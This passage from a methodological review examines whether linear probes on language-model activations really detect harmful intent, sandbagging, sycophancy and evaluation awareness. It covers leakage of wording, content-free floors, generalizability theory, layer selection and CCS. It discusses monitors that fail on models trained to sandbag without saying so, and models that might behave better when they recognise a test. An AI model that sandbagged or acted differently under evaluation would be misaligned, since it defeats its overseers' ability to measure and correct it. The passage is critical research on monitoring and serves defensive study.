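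GPT-4o then replaced the harmful terms in the malicious prompts with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts are benign, but the probe on Gemma-3-4b labelled only 24.4% of those from AdvBench, a set of malicious instructions, as benign. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probe labelled 82.7% of them benign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The probes also labelled 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts malicious.

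Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words, and the edits support this for probes trained on such data. A probe could do well on the training set by learning only these features, because all the prompts in AdvBench's style were malicious. The recovery after paraphrasing doesn't show that the probes detected harmless content, since a probe that flags only AdvBench's style would label almost any paraphrase harmless. Probes trained on one malicious dataset also missed most prompts from others. For example, a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench. But these figures are accuracies on prompts that all have the same correct label, so they depend on the threshold. A uniform shift in scores could produce a similar fall in accuracy even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

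Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) remove the revealing text instead of replacing it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as those in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Researchers already do this when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output. Filtering lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

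The paper also tests probes on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. Probes scored 0.58 on the models with a bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 on the sandbagging models, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89. The extra training these models received could itself have changed the representation the probes relied on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The filtering results are a more direct test, and they also suggest that the probes rely on wording. Even filtering may be incomplete if it only hides certain positions from the probe, because activations at later positions can carry information from the hidden tokens.

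### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML paper, tests probes for malicious intent on prompts with the most predictive words removed. On several language models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper describes probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

But a probe that had merely lost its signal would score about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe puts the malicious prompt below the benign one in about 90% of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score s gives

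AUROC(−s) = 1 − AUROC(s)

so the same probe with its sign flipped would score 0.90. Its scores still carry plenty of information about the labels. Li and colleagues make the same point about a different experiment, in which small, deliberate changes to the activations drove the AUROC to nearly zero: the ranking had reversed, and the information was still there.

Deleting words can reverse a probe's ranking. Suppose three malicious prompts score 3.2, 2.9 and 2.5, and three benign ones score 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, so the AUROC is 1.0. If each malicious prompt contains a keyword that contributes 4 points, deleting the keywords leaves scores of −0.8, −1.1 and −1.5. All three are now below every benign score, and the AUROC is 0. The probe could learn such weights because the keyword was always present in training and offset the low score of the remaining words. If malicious prompts lose more words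 than benign ones, the deletions may also make them shorter and less grammatical, and the probe may respond to that new difference.

The collapse is therefore good evidence that the original ranking depended on the deleted words, but the activations may still contain other information about intent. To test that, a researcher could train a new probe on the edited prompts and compare it with a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts. Deleting an equal number of random words from both classes would show how much of the change comes from damaging the text. *The Illusion of Intent* also includes a cleaner test, which uses benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary. Standard probes had weaknesses on that test too, and in a pilot study, training on such pairs improved performance substantially.

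### Keeping related prompts together

Leaks are harder to detect when the training set contains near-copies of test prompts. Li and colleagues randomly assigned rows of their dataset to training or testing, but the same requests recurred in different rows, so some of the test content also appeared in the training set.

The remedy is to split the data by group, so that examples sharing a template, scenario or original request all go to training or all go to testing. Near-duplicates can still fall in different groups. Researchers can catch them by computing the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of every two prompts, which is 1 when the vectors are identical, and merging two groups when a prompt in one is very similar to a prompt in the other. Tayebi Arasteh, for a different purpose, treats a similarity of 0.8 or more as near-identical. When the dataset contains matched contrasts,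 merging is safer than deleting near-duplicates, because deletion could discard one half of each pair. Tsatsos grouped the XSTest prompts by type and chose the layer with a further grouped split within the training data.

Grouping prevents a probe from recognising particular examples, but the probe can still use a cue that appears in all the groups. Li and colleagues therefore had to correct the item numbers as well as regroup the requests. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced such cues when they wrote the data for *Structured but Silent*. Their probes predict whether a user's request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. The three answers define eight classes. Each of the 210 scenarios contains one request from every class, so a probe can learn little about a request's class from its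 subject. All eight requests in a scenario stay on the same side of the split.

### Probing the embedding layer

Another check is to train the probe on the embedding layer, where each token's vector does not yet depend on the other tokens. If the researcher averages these vectors over a prompt of T tokens, the probe's score is

w · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)/T + b = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_T)/T + b

Each token contributes a fixed amount, whatever its context, so the probe computes a weighted word count. Similar words get similar weights, so it can generalise from "awful" to "dreadful", which TF-IDF cannot, but the two baselines scored almost the same in *From Encoding to Generation*.

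*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) describes a small experiment on Gemma 3 1B in which a probe learned to separate positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates. None of the 48 test prompts used a sentiment word from the training set, but the probe still scored 100% at the embedding layer, where the test words' vectors lay close to those of similar training words. Selectivity against shuffled labels peaked at 0.73 and didn't reveal that the probe could rely on this similarity between words.

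Leung then changed the task so that the label depended on both the adjective and a negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. No linear word counter can solve this, because it would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" without a negation and below it with one, but the difference between their weights is the same either way. Accuracy was exactly 50% at the embedding layer and rose to 100% by layer 8. The later layers had combined the two words into something a linear probe could read.

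Li and colleagues require a probe to beat the embedding-layer control by at least 10 points. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but a probe that does no better than the embedding layer is no evidence that the model computed the property. Wang and colleagues' results come close to this case, because their first-layer probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, which left little room for deeper layers to do better.

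### When a text classifier matches the probe

A text classifier that matches a probe doesn't prove that the probe reads only the wording. Two classifiers can reach the same score by different routes, and on a leaky dataset even a perfect detector of harm could do no better than a keyword counter that already scores 0.99. The table shows the scores that a pure keyword reader and a pure harm reader would give to four kinds of prompt:

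| Prompt | Keyword reader | Harm reader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | High | High |
| Harmless, with ordinary words | Low | Low |
| Harmless, with alarming words | High | Low |
| Harmful, with ordinary words | Low | High |

Many datasets consist mostly of harmful prompts with alarming words and harmless prompts with ordinary ones. On those prompts, a probe that detects harmfulness and a probe that detects alarming words give the same answers. To tell which kind of probe they have, a researcher needs to test it on harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts with ordinary ones.

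Choo and colleagues built such a test from 220 requests, each with a misleading cue. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The researchers compared probes on four models against three text-only classifiers, one based on E5, a separate neural network that turns sentences into vectors. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

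On the ordinary test set, the probes scored 92.5% to 94.8% and the text-only classifiers 83.3% to 86.0%. On the misleading requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% and the text-only classifiers 35.9% to 38.6%. The probes' margin over the best text-only classifier grew from 6.5–8.8 points to 19.5–23.6 points. If the probes had relied on the same cues as the text-only classifiers, their scores should have fallen about as far. But the probes still lost more than 30 points, so the misleading wording probably affected them too, unless the new requests were harder.

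Tayebi Arasteh describes two tests that can be run on existing data. The first uses pairs of claims with nearly identical words but different evidence grades. Counting words orders such pairs no better than chance, so a probe that orders them correctly must be using something else. The second adds the activations to the text classifier's score and measures the improvement. Adding them did not improve prediction of the evidence grades in any of the 22 models, which fits the paper's conclusion that the signal was largely lexical. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that a probe reads wording than failure on matched pairs, because even a probe that reads the concept adds little when words already predict the label well.

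A model may represent a concept even if the probe reads only wording. When Wang and colleagues asked their three models to classify the original prompts, accuracy was 96.5% to 100%. Keywords could have helped the models too, but the result suggests that the probes failed largely because of what they had learned from their training data. David and Fomin found that appending an instruction to classify the input improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUROC points. The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. They still don't claim that their probes read harmfulness itself.

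After correcting the numbering and regrouping the requests, Li and colleagues got results that are harder to attribute to wording alone. Their probes for harmful requests, applied unchanged to prompts from an outside source, scored 0.873 to 0.886, while a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.607. Another probe predicted from the prompt whether Llama-3.1-8B's response would be unsafe. It scored 0.973 when tested only on harmful requests, where detecting that a request is harmful would not help. Wording could still contribute if the model refuses some topics more readily than others, so this result should also be compared with that of a text-only classifier trained on the same harmful requests.

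## Can the way a score is computed create or reverse a finding?

Researchers who study the same property in similar models, with the same test prompts, can reach opposite conclusions. Their results also depend on which prompts they use to define the probe's direction, which layer they report, and how they combine many numbers into one score. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, provides a well-documented example. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards.

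Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their datasets, every question appears twice, once with the answer "(A)" and once with "(B)". One question asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. They scored the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a public benchmark, with half the prompts representing tests and half representing deployment (ordinary use). The AUROC at the best layer was 0.816.

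*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that larger models are predictably more aware of being evaluated. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied it to 11 models and found no such relationship. In the Gemma 2 family, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

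### One property, 36 pairs of framings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested whether the prompts used to build the probe could explain such a disagreement. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then placed each around identical task text. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 directions for each model. Noël did this for four sizes of Qwen2.5 and scored every direction on the SAD prompts.

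The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs in the table share the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. Each score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
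|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would have concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size under the agent framing but shrinks under the private chat framing. Noël calculates that the published correlation is +0.60 for Chaudhary and colleagues' models. Manek's 11 scores give about −0.55. Both fall within the range that Noël's framings produced.

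However, the range alone is weak evidence. With only four models, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are equally likely to have any correlation between −1 and +1, so 36 independent correlations would typically range from about −0.95 to +0.95. Noël therefore split the test prompts into random halves and, for each pair of framings, fitted the slope of score against log size in each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full test set. This suggests that the trend differs between pairs of framings, and that these differences largely hold on other test prompts.

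Both halves use the same four models, so this check doesn't test whether a framing's trend extends to other models. Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from another developer. The correlations again took both signs, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. But 83% were positive in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5, so the choice of framing matters more in some families than others.

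The directions also depend on the framing. Across ten models, directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.375 (an angle of about 68 degrees), while directions from the same pair, built on separate sets of tasks, had a similarity of 0.9995. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a similarity near zero, so directions from different pairs share a component. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to this shared component, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing.

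### Generalizability theory

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, to estimate how much the examiner, the questions and the day of the test each contribute to differences in scores. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide to the theory. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which for Noël is the model. The facets are the conditions that could acceptably have been different, such as the framing and the test items. A model's universe score is its average score over all acceptable conditions.

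The analysis starts with a generalizability study, which estimates how much of the variance in the observed scores comes from the object, the facets and their interactions. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more framings.

Some variation is harmless when the aim is to rank models. If one framing raises every model's score by 0.05, the ranking stays the same. If it raises the small models' scores and lowers the large ones', the ranking changes. The generalizability coefficient therefore counts only interactions with the model as error:

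Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here k is the number of pairs of framings the researcher averages over, and n is the number of blocks of test items (Noël used four). σ²_m measures how much the models' universe scores differ, σ²_mf measures how much framings change the differences between models, σ²_mi does the same for items, and σ²_res covers everything else that affects the comparison. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often aim for 0.80.

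On Qwen2.5, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores. With one pair of framings, as in the published studies, the coefficient was 0.018. The framing-by-model variance was 13.4 times the item-by-model variance, which is why adding framings helps much more than adding items.

If the number of items, n, grows without limit while the number of framings, k, stays at 1, the last two terms of the denominator vanish. The σ²_mf term remains, at about 46 times σ²_m, so the coefficient can reach only 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021. If k grows without limit while n stays at 4, the terms divided by k vanish, leaving an item term of about 0.85 times σ²_m, and the limit is 1/(1 + 0.85), or 0.541. A larger test set gives a more precise ranking of the models under one framing, but that ranking may not hold under another.

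A second coefficient, Φ, applies when the level of a score matters as well as the ranking, for example when a researcher compares the score with a fixed threshold. Φ also counts shifts common to all models as error, so it is never higher than Eρ². Noël reported a Φ of 0.014 for one pair of framings.

### How many framings are enough?

Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine pairs of framings to reach 0.80, assuming that models really differ by as much as the published scores suggest. Manek's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but Noël's scores for the same models span only 0.023 after averaging over framings. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, nine pairs would give less than 0.15 by the formula, and adding more framings could not raise the value above 0.541 with four blocks of items.

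The figure of nine is therefore for a favourable case, although Noël's measured variances for OLMo-2 give a similar figure, ten. An analysis that treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets requires 56 evaluation framings.

All these figures are imprecise because they come from so few models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings by three language models to illustrate the problem. The estimated variance between the models was 0.077 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 4.136). Noël's main analysis used four models, and the estimates changed considerably in the replications. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In all three families, however, the framing-by-model variance exceeded the variance between models.

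The size of the framing effect also depends on which framings count as acceptable. Kishore warns that paraphrases inflate the error if they change what is measured and hide it if they are nearly identical. Noël designed the framings instead of sampling them from other researchers' work, and a private chat differs from an agent's job in more than wording. The published probes don't use such framings, because their directions come from pairs of answers. Noël's results are good evidence that this kind of measurement can depend heavily on its prompts, but they don't show how much the published scores would change with different questions.

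A researcher could define the property to include one particular framing. In the theory's terms, framing would then be a fixed facet and would no longer count as error. This is legitimate, but the conclusion would apply only to that framing and couldn't support a general claim that larger models are more aware of being evaluated.

The problem also affects studies of AI preferences. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods to elicit eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance between models' preferences depended on the method. Hung estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 methods.

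### The best of many layers

The score that Noël and the two scaling studies compare across models is

S = max over layers ℓ of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|

Manek builds the direction from activations at the answer but scores a prompt by averaging over all its tokens, so the sign of the prompt's score has no fixed meaning. For this reason, the direction is rated by the absolute difference between its AUROC and 0.5, which is 0.2 for AUROCs of both 0.3 and 0.7. But a useless direction will almost never be rated exactly zero, and choosing the best layer raises its rating further.

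The effect of chance is easy to calculate. If a direction's scores have no relation to the labels, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₂ negative items has a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12 n₁n₂))

With 200 examples of each class, the AUROC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of √(401/480,000), or 0.029. Its distance from 0.5 at one layer averages 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.023. For the best of ten independent layers, the distance averages 1.88 standard deviations, or 0.054, and exceeds 0.081 one time in twenty. A researcher who picks the best layer and corrects for sign could therefore expect an AUROC of about 0.55 from a direction with no information.

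The layers of a real model are not independent, because each adds an update to the same residual stream. Noël estimates that the models in Chaudhary and colleagues' study had the equivalent of 4 to about 45 independent layers.

Noël measured the content-free floor, which is the score of a direction without the intended meaning, and found values much higher than chance would produce. The values reported for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models lay between 0.148 and 0.220. Even 0.148 is more than five standard deviations from chance, and a model would need millions of independent layers to reach it routinely by chance. The directions must therefore have picked up some real difference between the two classes.

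The test set probably explains this. Its evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël found that a classifier using only the counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated an evaluation, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The word classifier's score shows that the two classes differ in many ways unrelated to whether a model detects a test. It doesn't show that reading the text works better than probing, because the classifier learned from labelled SAD prompts and the probes did not.

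An arbitrary direction can pick up such differences even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let δ be the difference between the classes' mean activations, Σ the covariance matrix within each class, and u a random direction of length one. On average,

(δ·u)² = ‖δ‖²/d and the variance along u = tr(Σ)/d

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates. The number of dimensions d cancels when one quantity is divided by the other, so how well a random direction separates the classes depends on ‖δ‖²/tr(Σ). From the measured ratio, Noël predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer. The observed value was 0.599.

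*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the effect of format by training a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from users' requests, then having another model rewrite some of the requests as benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

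A new probe trained on both formats in both classes mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. That improvement may overstate what the probe learned about evaluation, because it could have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations, and the evaluation prompts came from other datasets.

### Building a content-free floor

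A fair floor should go through every step that produced the published score, with only the meaning of the direction removed. Suppose aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. The original direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ over n questions. To make a content-free version, Noël gives each difference a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1:

v(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

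For example, if three questions have differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), the original direction is their mean, (2, 0). With the signs +, − and +, the mean becomes (4/3, 2/3). Flipping signs preserves the size of every difference and the pairing of answers, but the direction no longer points consistently from one answer to the other. Each question should have the same sign at every layer to preserve the correlations between layers.

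The researcher scores the new direction on the real test set at every layer, takes the largest |AUROC − 0.5|, and repeats the process many times. Noël used 200 sets of signs. The floor is the mean of the 200 scores, and their standard deviation shows how far a real score must rise above it to stand out. A published score of 0.211, with a floor of 0.148 and a standard deviation of 0.030, is about two standard deviations above the floor.

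Noël applied this test to Manek's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the published scores, so Noël tested both. The floors were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. One model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with one format, and two different models did with the other, so no model passed with both. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.190 was below both of its floors, 0.220 and 0.203.

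Nguyen and colleagues included random directions as a control, which scored 0.517 compared with their probe's 0.816. But random directions are as likely to rank the classes backwards as forwards, so without the absolute value their average AUROC will be close to 0.5, however well each one separates the prompts. The control also used only the probe's layer, which they had chosen as the best of 80. Repeating that selection for the random directions would have raised their score, although perhaps not to 0.816.

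The score expected by chance can also be far from 0.5 for other measures. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a small model still encodes passages after being trained to forget them. They took the highest accuracy over five depths and subtracted any accuracy below 0.5 from 1, as if the labels were reversed. With randomly permuted labels, one result in twenty exceeded 0.929.

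Subtracting the floor doesn't necessarily make a score valid. When Noël expressed the scores of seven models as standard deviations above their floors, the coefficient for ranking models rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models had average scores below their floors, so on average their directions did worse than meaningless ones. The corrected scores measured this shortfall more reliably, which is of little use for comparing evaluation awareness. Kishore shows the same limitation by building a preference for long answers into the simulated ratings. The ratings remained highly consistent across prompts and models because all the models shared the bias.

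### Choices that papers leave out

Two researchers who follow the same published description may write different code. Noël had to decide which layers to include in the maximum, whether to drop start-of-text and whitespace tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. The published descriptions did not specify any of these choices. Noël ran 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the description, and treated pipeline version as another facet. Pipeline version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component. When Noël counted differences between versions as error, the coefficient fell from 0.526 to 0.041.

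Even small details of text formatting can reverse a finding. During Noël's project, Windows-style line breaks left over from a file conversion changed how the model split the text into tokens, and that alone reversed the sign of a main result.

Prompt formatting can matter just as much. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), and the default template gave a substantially higher peak. For Manek's smallest Qwen2.5 model, the two formats in the released code produced floors of 0.148 and 0.206. The published score of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the first floor but practically equal to the second.

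Using identical code for every model doesn't always make their scores comparable, because tokenisers differ. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or the end of the sequence instead of the answer. They adjusted the position for each architecture so that the probe always read the answer's closing bracket. This makes the models more comparable, but readers need to know about the adjustment to reproduce the scores.

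### What remains of the published results

Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result held after the one correction Noël could apply to it. Larger models tend to have more layers, so choosing the best layer could by itself make scores rise with model size. Noël estimated how much that choice raised each model's score. The increase was 30% of the reported score for the median model, but it barely grew with model size. Subtracting it reduced the correlation only from +0.600 to +0.561.

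Noël did not run the sign-flip test on that study, because it would have required the original contrastive prompts and new runs of 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. So the result could still depend on the format of the test prompts or on the questions that defined the direction.

Manek's main finding was that the best layer is late in the network in small models and early in large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the network at 3 billion parameters and 2% at 14 billion. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network for the median model, and across as much as 83%. Many layers had almost the same AUROC, so small changes in the test set could change which one ranked first.

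The reported shift is larger than the median movement, so it may be real. But a single best layer per model can't establish that, so Noël classes the finding as "not identified" rather than false. Reporting how often each layer scores best when the items are resampled would show whether the small and large models differ.

Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of their main analysis because the models' scores followed an anomalous pattern. They linked this pattern to reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Noël points out that such contamination is a property of the model, so it should raise the model's score under any framing. In Noël's data, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs of framings and lower under the other 18. So we can't conclude from the pattern alone that contamination is the cause.

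Two of the released score files appear to have their rows and columns swapped, and the sign of one study's trend depends on which arrangement was intended. Noël has asked both research teams about the discrepancy, which remains unresolved. The released data made this reanalysis possible, and few similar studies publish enough data to be checked in the same way.

### Choosing a layer without the test labels

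Studies still commonly report the score from whichever layer does best on the test set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six models. A score of 0.7 is 0.2 above chance, which is within the range of floors that Noël measured on SAD. Floors differ between prompts and probes, so each study needs to measure its own, and this comparison doesn't refute the result.

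Nguyen and colleagues used the SAD prompts to choose both the layer and the classification threshold, so their AUROC of 0.816 on those prompts is probably somewhat too high. They then applied the chosen probe and threshold to other datasets, which is a fairer test because they hadn't used those datasets to make either choice.

When there is no separate dataset, researchers can use nested cross-validation to keep the test data out of the choice of layer. They set aside one part of the data, called the outer fold, and choose the layer by cross-validation within the rest. They then score the probe at that layer once on the outer fold. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the scores.

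*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict whether a model's code will be correct. Over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, the method chose layer 30 most often, but only 16 times, compared with 13 for layer 29. That is too small a difference to conclude that layer 30 is where the model represents correctness.

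If matched contrasts are split across cross-validation folds, the researcher might choose the layer that best recognises individual pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by keeping both members of each pair in the same fold, and it chooses the layer by cross-validation on the training data alone.

Choosing a layer or other setting by its test score often raises the reported accuracy only slightly. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties of words, such as their last letter. The best of 12 layers on the test set was only 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than layers chosen on held-out data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports little bias, but its comparison is less informative because it compares nested cross-validation with a fixed number of dimensions,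 not with the setting that had the best test score.

These small gains are consistent with the calculation for ten layers, because picking the highest-scoring layer adds little when many layers carry a strong signal. The gain is largest when the probe is weak or the test set is small.

The rule for choosing a layer can also affect a comparison between conditions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* measures how much AUROC probes lose when medical text changes from a textbook style to other styles. The average loss was 0.095 when the researchers chose the best layer separately for each style, 0.080 when they used the single layer that did best on average across styles, and 0.160 when they chose a layer using only textbook text. The last figure is the most relevant to a deployed monitor, which may receive text in styles that its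 builders never tested.

Cross-validation can also make a result look more certain than it is. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the five scores are not independent. Repeated random splits have the further problem that the same examples recur in different test sets. If J scores have standard deviation σ and an average correlation r, the standard error of their mean is

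σ √((1 − r)/J + r)

With 50 splits, this gives 0.14σ with no correlation and 0.46σ with a correlation of 0.2. Adding random splits would never bring the second figure below 0.45σ, because they reuse the same examples.

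## How much does a probe change when it is fitted again?

Each random split in cross-validation produces a new probe as well as a new score. Sometimes the new probe gives the same readings with different weights, but sometimes it reads a different property altogether. The risk of this depends largely on whether the fitting procedure has one solution or many.

### Fitting with one solution

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights minimises

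J(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where sᵢ is the probe's score for example i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is convex and the penalty curves upwards in every direction of w, so the sum has a single minimum. Two researchers who use the same activations and the same λ, and who run the optimiser until it converges, get the same probe whatever random numbers they started from.

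The remaining variation comes from the data, the scaling and the point where training stops. A new sample of prompts changes which weights minimize the training objective. Scaling matters because the same penalty formula applies to every weight. If one coordinate's values become ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size has the same effect on the score but only one hundredth of the penalty, so the probe relies more on that coordinate.

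Without a penalty, the loss may have no minimum. When a probe can separate its training data perfectly, as it usually can with 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, doubling the weights lowers the loss, so the result depends on when the optimiser stops. It also depends on where the optimiser starts. In plain gradient descent, every update to w is a weighted sum of the training activations. Those 450 activations span at most 450 dimensions, so in the other 3,646 the probe keeps its random starting weights however long training lasts. These weights don't affect the training scores, but they add noise to the scores of new prompts. Starting with all weights at zero avoids this problem.

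Even the choice of optimiser can change a probe's accuracy. When EleutherAI trained linear probes on averaged activations, LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss, generally gave higher accuracy than AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks. The loss is convex, so the most likely explanations are that AdamW stopped before reaching the minimum or that the two runs applied the regularisation penalty differently.

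### Fitting with many solutions

A probe with a hidden layer has many solutions. Some are equivalent, since ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the probe's outputs. Others fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs on new prompts.

Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, have the same problem. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token. Yet on one collection of datasets, EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight heads sometimes scored lower than last-token probes. Either the optimiser failed to find the simpler solution or the extra flexibility led to overfitting.

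Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed, the number that determines a probe's starting weights. They trained each of their designs for detecting cyberattack requests with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on validation data. Using this seed instead of the median one lowered the test loss (a weighted error rate) by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median design. Changing the design had a much larger effect. At the median seed, a simple linear probe had a loss of 0.064 and the best design had a loss of 0.025. But a few designs varied far more between seeds than the rest, and the seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one chosen using validation data.

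### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised probes, fitted without labels, can even detect different things when fitted again. The best-studied example is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find what a model treats as true. CCS avoids human labels because they record what people believe, which may be wrong or differ from what the model has learned.

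For each yes–no question, the method creates two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. It then fits a linear probe that gives each statement a probability p of being true, by minimising the average of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

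The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which answer is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher test accuracy. The table also shows why the problem isn't convex, since the point halfway between the two good solutions is worse than either. Burns and colleagues therefore ran the optimiser ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression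 trained on labels.

The method relies on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no support to this idea. Take any yes–no feature h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

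L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

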